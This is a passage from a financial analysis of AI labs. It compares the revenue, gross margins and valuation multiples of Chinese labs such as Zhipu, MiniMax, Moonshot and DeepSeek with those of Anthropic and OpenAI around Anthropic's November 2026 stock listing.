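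Open weights probably reduce Zhipu's revenue more by keeping its prices low than by drawing customers away. If Zhipu tried to charge several times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash, customers could move to one of 26 other hosts and keep using the same model, whereas Anthropic's customers can switch only by changing models. Zhipu also loses business to hosts that sell outside OpenRouter, which these figures don't include.

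Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek is more extreme, with only about 8% of what customers spend on its models going to the company. This figure probably covers only one or a few marketplaces. If it applied to all sales, DeepSeek's ARR of US$0.5 billion to US$1 billion would imply total spending of US$6 billion to US$12.5 billion on its models. The top of that range is more than all six Chinese companies earn.

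Some developers have started asking hosts for a share of the revenue from their models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July under a modified licence, which requires businesses that sell access to the model and have more than US$20 million of annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot was also seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. In October Amazon added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to its cloud service and agreed to share the revenue, though neither company disclosed the split.

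These agreements may be hard to enforce. US copyright law generally protects only work by human authors, and a model's weights come from an automated training process, so it is unclear whether anyone can own the copyright in them. A developer would also struggle to find out which model a host was running and how much the host earned from it. Moonshot can't collect anything from businesses that use K3 internally, because its licence exempts them.

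### Prices and gross margins

A standard task costs US$0.04 to US$0.50 on most leading Chinese models and about US$2 to US$4 on the most expensive Claude models, according to the Rhodium figures in Huxiu's article. The Claude models therefore cost 4 to 100 times as much, depending on which models are compared.

List prices per token differ much less. aiproem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.1 cost about 70% less than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for output and about 50% less for input. The gap is smaller partly because Sonnet is not Anthropic's most expensive model. Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job. In programming, most of what customers pay for is text the model has already read in the session, which labs sell at a discount. aiproem therefore thinks list prices make Chinese labs' margins look worse than they are.

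The published margins vary enormously.

| | API gross margin |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 83% in July (Rhodium), 70% to 80% for its V4 models (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic | More than 80% (Rhodium) |
| Zhipu | 24.6% in the first half of 2026 |

DeepSeek sells cheap open-weights models, as Zhipu does, but its estimated margin is about three times as high. Low prices and open weights therefore don't have to mean low margins. Zhang reports that Epoch AI attributes DeepSeek's margin largely to how efficiently it runs its models and to its use of more than 70% of its computing power for training.

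The difference between Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gross margins may be partly due to accounting. Companies count the cost of training models as research spending, which gross margin excludes. If DeepSeek needs only a small part of its computers to serve customers, most of their cost is left out of its gross margin. Zhipu's margin comes from published accounts, while outsiders estimated DeepSeek's, so the true difference could be much smaller.

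A lab with an 83% margin could still lose money if it had to keep paying for new models. MiniMax spent 2.5 times its first-half revenue on research. It handled 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, but its ARR rose only about fivefold between February and August, so its revenue per token fell by roughly three-quarters. Customers may have moved to cheaper models or reused more text at a discount, and M3's price cut would have contributed.

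Prices for Chinese and American models had begun to converge by the summer. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, reported in August that leading Chinese developers were raising prices and introducing commercial licences. On 30 July, OpenAI had cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Cheaper American models threaten Zhipu and MiniMax because they give customers less reason to choose a Chinese model to save money.

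### Whether Chinese customers explain the gap

One explanation for the low revenue is that customers in China pay differently, regardless of how good the models are. LeadLeo Research Institute makes a version of this argument in Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*. In other markets, people subscribe and developers pay model companies directly for API access. In China, most demand comes from businesses, which buy AI through cloud platforms or as projects, and AI companies attract users with free or very cheap services. LeadLeo also mentions government policy, the small number of large suppliers and Chinese payment habits.

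ByteDance's accounts are good evidence that even a lab that won every customer on China's public clouds in 2025 would have been small. ByteDance handled 49.5% of the tokens those clouds processed for customers that year and earned about US$221 million from model access. If its competitors charged similar prices, the entire market was worth about US$450 million, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue.

Chinese consumers also pay little for chatbots. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, but Goldman Sachs found limited paid use of the leading Chinese chatbots, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Zhipu charges RMB79 (about US$12) for its chatbot subscription, while ChatGPT Plus starts at US$20.

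But free users are common outside China too. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid in 2025, compared with 6% of the monthly users of MiniMax's apps. OpenAI earns much more than MiniMax because it has far more paying users and charges each of them more.

MiniMax made 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Zhipu, according to Epoch AI's study of Chinese AI job advertisements. MiniMax still earned less than Zhipu, which also weakens the argument that Chinese customers are to blame for the gap.

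Customers who can choose freely between Chinese and American models provide a better test. Vercel, an American software company, runs a gateway through which developers buy access to many models. MarketScale reported that in June 2026 Chinese models handled nearly a third of the tokens there, but four American model developers received 95% of the spending. Customers paid roughly nine times as much per token for non-Chinese models, most of which were American, as for Chinese ones. Chinese payment habits can't explain that difference. Presumably the customers thought American models were worth the extra money for their more difficult work.

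Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index. But foreign customers pay for Chinese models that are among the best. ByteDance's Seedance received nearly half of all spending on video through Vercel's gateway while producing about a third of the videos.

Zhipu's growth is also hard to attribute to a change in Chinese customers' spending habits. Its API platform's ARR rose from US$74 million in January to US$1.6 billion in August. Those habits can't have changed that much in seven months, but Zhipu had released much better programming models.

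Politics limits sales abroad as well. Several American states have banned DeepSeek from official computer networks, according to *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, an Economist article from January 2026. Large companies that worry about sending data to China can run an open model on their own computers, but this earns the developer nothing.

LeadLeo's explanation works well for revenue inside China, where prices were so low that even the market leader earned little. It explains much less well why foreign customers who use Chinese models spend most of their money on American ones. The capability gap and open weights matter more outside China, where most of the money is.

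### What a high multiple assumes

An investor who pays 50 times ARR expects revenue to grow a great deal. The amount depends on the return the investor wants and on the multiple at which the shares will trade later. If *r* is the yearly return and *n* the number of years, ARR must grow by a factor of

(multiple today ÷ multiple at the end) × (1 + r)ⁿ.

Suppose that Moonshot's investors want 20% a year for five years, and that the company then trades at 15 times ARR, as Anthropic did on its September revenue. The calculation is

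(50 ÷ 15) × 1.2⁵ ≈ 3.33 × 2.49 ≈ 8.3,

so Moonshot's ARR must rise from US$1 billion to US$8.3 billion. The table repeats the calculation for the other labs, with the same required return and final multiple.

| | ARR now (US$ billion) | ARR needed in five years (US$ billion) | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 1.3 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 65 | 160 | 20% |
| Zhipu, at its 26 October value | 1.6 | 5.0 | 26% |
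| OpenAI | 40 | 141 | 29% |
| Moonshot | 1 | 8.3 | 53% |
| DeepSeek (Rhodium's ARR) | 0.5 | 12.3 | 90% |

None of these growth rates looks impossible for companies whose revenue has multiplied within months. But Frost & Sullivan expected China's whole market for large language models to be worth US$14.5 billion a year by 2030, so Moonshot would need more than half of that market, or large sales abroad.

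The calculation also favors the Chinese labs, because it ignores the new shares they will probably all have to issue and assumes that investors will eventually pay as much per dollar of their revenue as they do for Anthropic's. If Moonshot ended up with a gross margin of 25%, like Zhipu's API business, while Anthropic kept 80%, valuing both at the same multiple of gross profit would give Moonshot a final revenue multiple of about 4.7. It would then need an ARR of about US$26 billion.

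Huxiu describes another assumption behind these prices, that money now going to cloud companies and app developers will later go to the labs that made the models. Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 7 to 13 September, nearly three times as many as American models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Optimists see many users whom the labs haven't yet charged, though many of these users chose the models because they were cheap and might leave if the labs raised prices. OpenRouter's figures also exaggerate the Chinese lead, because large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic usually buy from them directly.

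Until customers pay more, the labs depend on investors. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek raised about RMB9 billion from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised RMB179 billion (about US$27 billion) from private investors and share sales, more than six times their combined ARR. Rhodium Group found that Chinese AI companies rely mainly on shares and bank loans and have hardly used the bond market, while five large American technology companies raised a net US$163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026. Rhodium concluded that further expansion in China probably depends on stock market conditions.

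When a company's multiple falls, the growth that was supposed to justify it can slow, because raising the same amount by selling shares means giving up more of the company. On 13 September Zhipu raised another US$5 billion from new shares and interest-free convertible bonds. Six weeks later the company was worth US$30.2 billion, and buyers of US$5 billion in new shares would have owned about a seventh of it.

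## Anthropic's listing in November 2026 and the gap in early December

Anthropic published its prospectus, which included its accounts, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Zhipu and MiniMax already had Hong Kong share prices and published accounts, but anyone comparing Anthropic with them had until then had to rely on a price that a few investors had negotiated privately and on occasional announcements of ARR.

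### What the prospectus disclosed

Anthropic's revenue rose from US$41 million in 2023 to US$386 million in 2024 and US$4.585 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's October article on the filing. In the first half of 2026 it was US$16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports revenue of US$33.2 billion for the first nine months, up from US$2.5 billion a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was therefore slightly higher than revenue for the whole first half.

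Most of this growth seems to have come from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Greg Isenberg, an American investor, pointed out that a good software company has a rate of about 120%. Anthropic's rate can't last long, because customers' budgets are limited.

Anthropic was also close to breaking even, with an operating loss of US$693 million in the first half, or 4% of revenue. Its operations brought in US$3.9 billion of cash. Zhipu and MiniMax each used cash equal to several times their revenue over the same six months.

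The net loss was far larger, at US$80.7 billion for the first half and US$104 billion for nine months. Almost all of it came from the same kind of accounting effect that inflated MiniMax's losses before its listing. Investors held convertible debt and other contracts that they could later turn into shares, and Anthropic recorded a loss as its rising valuation made these contracts more valuable. This accounted for US$72.4 billion of the first-half loss, and another US$8.8 billion came mainly from similar revaluations. The operating loss was less than 1% of the total.

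The computing contracts are a more serious concern. Anthropic has promised to buy about US$269 billion of computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft under contracts it can't cancel, even if its growth stops. That is four years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and seven times the combined value of Zhipu and MiniMax on the day of the filing. Anthropic had US$132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it would have needed more sales or more money from investors to cover the contracts.

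### Why the margins don't compare

Anthropic didn't publish a gross margin. Since 2025 it has sorted its costs by type (computing, staff, sales and so on), and its computing figure combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of training new models and running them internally. Zhipu and MiniMax count training as research spending, which gross margin leaves out.

Anthropic spent US$8.9 billion on computing in the first half, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. That leaves a margin of 45%, compared with 26.4% at Zhipu and 17.9% at MiniMax. The comparison understates Anthropic's advantage because only its margin is calculated after training costs. But Anthropic's margin leaves out the fees it pays to the cloud companies that sell its models, and customers who buy through them account for 48% of its revenue.

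Anthropic's gross margin would be about 26% if all its computing, plus the US$3.2 billion it spent on sales, marketing and cloud companies' fees, counted as the cost of serving customers. That equals Zhipu's margin without any training costs. This calculation deliberately overstates the cost, so Anthropic's true margin must be higher. PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% for the second quarter from data on Anthropic's computing. According to Huxiu, Rhodium estimated about 65% for the company and more than 80% for API access.

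Total costs are easier to compare. For each dollar of first-half revenue, Anthropic spent US$1.04, including staff, sales and administration. Zhipu spent about US$3.00 on serving customers and research alone, and MiniMax about US$3.40.

### The offering

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at US$70 to US$78 each. Investors ordered nearly seven times that number, so it sold 980 million at US$83 (Anthropic, 2026). Underwriters then took up their option on another 147 million, and seven technology companies bought non-voting shares at the same price in a private placement. The table uses the share numbers that Anthropic (2026) published when the sale closed on 20 November.

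| | Shares (million) | Total raised (US$ billion) | Anthropic's part (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering as priced | 980 | 81.3 | 79.4 |
| Underwriters' extra shares | 147 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Private placement | 313 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Total | 1,440 | 119.5 | 117.6 |

Anthropic's seven co-founders sold the remaining US$2 billion of shares. Press reports of the sum raised range from US$68 billion to US$119.5 billion, mostly because they include different rows of this table. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) gives the lowest figure, which is the final price multiplied by the number of shares originally planned.

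Even without the private placement, the offering raised about 80 times as much as Zhipu's and MiniMax's January offerings combined. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested US$26 billion in the placement. All seven make chips or sell computing power, so some of that money will probably return to them through Anthropic's spending on computing.

Reports of Anthropic's value need more care. At US$83 a share the press valued it at about US$1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at US$97, a gain of 17%, but Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower value. The two figures imply different numbers of shares:

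US$1.49 trillion ÷ US$83 ≈ 18.0 billion shares

US$1.3 trillion ÷ US$97 ≈ 13.4 billion shares.

Dina describes the larger valuation as fully diluted, meaning it includes shares Anthropic would have to issue if people used their stock options and similar rights. Bhuiyan's figure presumably counts only existing shares. Anthropic was worth US$1.74 trillion at the first day's close on the larger share count, and US$1.11 trillion at the offer price on the smaller one.

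The larger share count is better for comparing Anthropic's valuation with those from its earlier funding rounds, because post-money valuations usually include options. The smaller count is better for comparisons with Zhipu and MiniMax, whose market capitalisations include only issued shares. The choice changes any size gap by about a third.

As in Hong Kong, trading in a small part of the company sets the price. Anthropic's offering was about 8% of its issued shares, similar to Zhipu's 8.5%. But the stock Anthropic sold to the public was worth US$93.5 billion, compared with about US$175 million for the Zhipu shares that investors could trade in January. A few buyers therefore can't move Anthropic's share price nearly as easily.

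Investors paid more than Anthropic had first asked, despite an unusual warning in the prospectus that it might delay models, give up short-term revenue or make other decisions that don't maximise profit. They also accepted that a trust with no duty to maximise shareholders' returns can elect most of the company's directors.

PitchBook estimated that even Anthropic's May valuation of US$965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of US$345 billion to US$450 billion in 2030. The low end of that revenue range is about ten times Anthropic's revenue over the year to September.

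### Whether Anthropic was the first AI company to list

Oreskovic calls Anthropic the "first pure-play maker of frontier AI models to go public". SpaceX, which listed in June, also develops AI models but earns money from rockets, while Google and Meta have large businesses in search and social media.

Zhipu and MiniMax are just as specialised as Anthropic and had listed ten months earlier, so Anthropic was the first specialised frontier lab to list only if "frontier" excludes them. That use of the word is defensible, since Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. Anthropic was the first American company of its kind to list and the third in the world.

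The scarcity of listed companies that only develop AI models had helped to support Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices in Hong Kong. From 19 November, investors who wanted shares in such a company could buy Anthropic instead.

### The comparison at a valuation of US$1.5 trillion

In late October, before the offering, investors were discussing valuations of US$1.5 trillion to US$2 trillion for Anthropic. Huxiu used the lower figure in two comparisons published on the same day, but they ranked the three companies differently.

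| Late October | Zhipu | Anthropic | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (US$ billion) | 30.2 | 1,500 | 7.9 |
| Revenue, twelve months to June (US$ million) | 223 | 19,700 | 166 |
| Multiple of that revenue | 129 | 76 | 44 |
| ARR (US$ million) | 1,600 | 67,200 | 800 |
| ARR multiple | 19 | 22 | 10 |
| ARR ÷ twelve-month revenue | 7.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

The values and ARR multiples are for 26 October. The revenue multiples use Hong Kong prices from four days earlier, when Zhipu and MiniMax were worth slightly less, but this does not change the order.

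Zhipu was the most expensive company relative to past revenue, at 129 times, while Anthropic was the most expensive relative to ARR, at 22 times. MiniMax was the cheapest on both measures. The last row shows that Zhipu's ARR was more than seven times its revenue over the past year, because most of its growth came after June, while Anthropic's ARR was only 3.4 times its revenue. Switching from past revenue to ARR therefore lowers Zhipu's multiple enough to put it below Anthropic's.

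Zhipu was worth 2.0% as much as Anthropic. On past revenue, it had 1.1% of Anthropic's sales and 1.8 times its multiple. On ARR, it had 2.4% of the sales and 0.85 times the multiple. Both pairs multiply to 2.0%, so the choice of measure doesn't change the size gap.

ARR is normally the better guide for companies growing this fast, but Zhipu's is the least reliable number in the table. Its ARR of US$1.6 billion was hard to reconcile with its half-year accounts, and if the true figure was 15% lower, its multiple would be about 22, the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic didn't disclose its ARR either, and Huxiu took the US$67.2 billion from an outside estimate. That estimate is easier to check, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of US$16.9 billion comes to US$68 billion a year.

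Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales affects its multiple less than it might have. In January, nobody outside the company knew how much of its revenue went to cloud companies in fees. It spent 19% of first-half revenue on sales, marketing and those fees combined, so subtracting the fees from revenue could raise its multiple from 76 to at most 94, still well below Zhipu's 129.

The figures for revenue to June were also out of date by the time Anthropic listed. Its revenue for the twelve months to September was

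33.2 + 4.585 − 2.5 ≈ US$35.3 billion.

With one more quarter of accounts, Anthropic's multiple at US$1.5 trillion is 43 instead of 76. Anthropic then looks slightly cheaper than MiniMax, but only because the Chinese labs' figures still stop in June.

A rough update for the Chinese labs puts Anthropic, with a multiple of 43, back between Zhipu and MiniMax, as in October. Zhipu's reported ARR was US$1 billion in July, US$1.6 billion in August and US$1.8 billion in September. If it earned a twelfth of the reported figure in each of those months, its revenue over twelve months would be about US$550 million and its October multiple about 55. If MiniMax earned at its August rate all quarter, its multiple would be about 23. Zhipu's premium would be much smaller than the one Huxiu found, though it depends on the ARR figures that are hardest to verify.

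### The Hong Kong shares in November

Before the offering, Huxiu suggested that Anthropic would become a benchmark for pricing other AI labs. If it listed at a high multiple and kept growing, investors might pay more for Zhipu and MiniMax too. If its shares fell, theirs might also fall, despite their lower multiples.

At first the Hong Kong market behaved as the optimistic version predicts. On 27 October, the first trading day after the filing, Zhipu rose about 8% by early afternoon, and MiniMax rose by less. But technology shares were already falling worldwide. By 18 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large American companies, was 13% below its early October peak. Investors were worried about public opposition to data centres and stricter regulation, and Nvidia had just removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

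The table shows the two stocks' main movements. Most of the November figures come from Securities Times' *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*, an article on MiniMax's new model, and the brief market notices published with it. The 24 November figures come from National Business Daily's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026).

| 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October, early afternoon | Up 8% | Up by less |
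| 16 November, morning | Down more than 10% | Down more than 13% |
| 20 November, morning | Down more than 9% | Down more than 10% |
| 24 November, morning | Up 15%, then down 3% | Down almost 1% |
| 25 November, close | – | Down 13.8% |
| 27 November, afternoon | Up more than 20% | Up more than 20% |
| 3 December, close | Up more than 3% | Up more than 19% |
| 4 December, close | Up more than 2% | Up more than 17% |

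The fall on 20 November is the hardest to reconcile with the anchor theory. Anthropic had priced its shares above the planned range and gained 17% on its first day, yet both Chinese stocks dropped about a tenth when Hong Kong opened the next morning. Some investors may have sold them to buy Anthropic. China Innovation Watch had argued in January that a large American listing could absorb money that would otherwise go to the Chinese labs. But both stocks had fallen by similar amounts four days earlier, before Anthropic listed, so the drop on 20 November is weak evidence that investors were switching.

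Buying by mainland investors didn't stop the decline either. Between 16 and 18 November they bought HK$596 million more MiniMax stock through Stock Connect than they sold, and the shares still fell 21%. In June, Zhipu's price had risen partly because investors expected such purchases.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares rose 31% that day. Zhipu's shares jumped 15% the next morning, then lost the whole gain within two hours. MiniMax fell to HK$87.40 on 25 November, its lowest close since listing. It had lost half its value since 26 October and 93% since its March peak.

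Anthropic's shares also fell and then recovered. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), they traded at roughly US$82 around 24 November, just below the offer price, and above US$110 on 1 December. Part of that recovery probably came from funds that had to buy the stock when it joined indexes of large companies. All three stocks were weak in the same week and rose soon afterwards, which suggests that general investor sentiment about AI explains much of the movement. But the Chinese shares fell much further, with Zhipu losing about 35% between 26 October and 24 November.

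MiniMax's rebound in December had a more specific cause, the release of M4 on the evening of 3 December. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3, and runs on chips from Huawei and Alibaba. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that a Huawei chip running M4 produced text three times as fast as a more powerful Nvidia chip running Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. The test compared different models, so much of the difference in speed comes from M4's design. Still, a lab that can serve customers quickly on Chinese chips is less vulnerable to US export controls.

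Securities Times attributes the gains on both 3 and 4 December to M4. But *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%* (Ma, 2026) reported the 3 December gain at that day's close, hours before M4 was released. Investors may have expected the model, since MiniMax had published impressive code-breaking results from an internal model on 22 November. On 4 December the shares rose more than 45% during trading but lost over half of that gain by the close (Eastmoney, *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌*, 2026). Hong Kong's main technology index fell on both days, so the rise was not part of a wider rally.

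### The gap between the listed companies

MiniMax's shares reached HK$169 on the morning of Monday 7 December, up 8.75%, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX-W涨超8%* (2026). That implies a close of about HK$155.40 on Friday 4 December. At that price, MiniMax's 349 million shares were worth HK$54 billion, or US$7.0 billion.

Zhipu's value is less certain. Its shares traded at HK$329.40 on the morning of 24 November, and it had about 466 million shares after its July share sale, which makes it worth HK$153 billion (US$19.7 billion). This excludes the shares it sold in September, which would add a little.

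Zhipu's shares rose 8.5% early on 1 December, according to National Business Daily's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026), and were down more than 10% during trading the next day, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026). If they performed about as well as MiniMax's until 2 December, then gained 3% and 2% on the following two days, they ended the week near HK$380, which would make the company worth about US$23 billion. This estimate could easily be 15% too high or too low.

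The next table compares these values under both counts of Anthropic's shares. It uses a share price of US$82 for 24 November and US$110, the 1 December price, for early December.

| As a percentage of Anthropic | 24 November, issued shares | 24 November, fully diluted | Early December, issued shares | Early December, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% (estimate) | 1.2% (estimate) |
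| MiniMax | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Zhipu was therefore worth between 1% and 2% as much as Anthropic, down from 2.6% in January, and MiniMax was worth about 0.5% as much or less, down from 4.0%. The gap with Anthropic had widened by a factor of about two for Zhipu and about eight or more for MiniMax.

Zhipu and MiniMax were also no longer more expensive than Anthropic relative to ARR.

| Early December | Value (US$ billion) | ARR multiple | Multiple of twelve-month revenue |
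|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fully diluted | 1,970 | 29 | 56 (to September) |
| Anthropic, issued shares | 1,470 | 22 | 42 (to September) |
| Zhipu (estimate) | 23 | 14 | 102 (to June) |
| MiniMax | 7.0 | 9 | 42 (to June) |

In January, investors paid more per dollar of ARR for both Chinese labs than for Anthropic. By December, they were paying US$14 per dollar of ARR for Zhipu, US$9 for MiniMax and at least US$22 for Anthropic. The Chinese labs' ARR figures date from August, so their actual December multiples were probably lower. Zhipu looks expensive only in the last column, which uses revenue from a period that ended before most of its growth.

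Anthropic's higher multiple was justified for at least two reasons. It generated cash, while Zhipu and MiniMax spent more than they took in, and its revenue had risen much faster than its computing costs. A dollar of its ARR was therefore more likely to become profit.

Huxiu's article on MiniMax's fall predicts that the gap will grow, and argues that American labs have better customers. Software and financial companies, which are numerous in the United States, use AI for their core work and care more about quality than price. Many Chinese customers are manufacturers and wholesalers that use it for reports and data entry, and their AI projects often don't pay for themselves. Chinese customers also have less money to spend. In the first half of 2024, China's listed software companies made profits of only 0.2% of revenue.

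The argument fits Zhipu better than MiniMax, which earned 61% of its first-half revenue outside China and still had the lower multiple. Some of the evidence is old, including a comparison of American and Chinese manufacturers' profits from 2020. But the argument helps explain why neither lab had a gross margin above 30% despite growing fast.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI was still private in early December and did not plan to list until 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its last completed funding round, in March, had valued it at US$852 billion. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI had reduced its target for a private valuation to US$1.25 trillion. That target is weaker evidence than a completed round or a share price because it is only the valuation OpenAI hoped investors would accept.

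OpenAI's recent results help explain why it lowered its target. Its third-quarter revenue was US$10 billion, compared with Anthropic's US$17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounting differs. Its ARR was about US$50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections.

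At its target valuation of US$1.25 trillion, OpenAI would be valued at 25 times ARR, within the range for Anthropic. At its March valuation of US$852 billion, the multiple is 17, slightly above Zhipu's. The size gap with OpenAI depends just as much on which valuation is right. Zhipu was worth about 1.8% of the target, the same share of OpenAI's value as in January, or 2.7% of the March valuation. MiniMax was worth 0.6% of the target and 0.8% of the March valuation, down from 2.8% in January.
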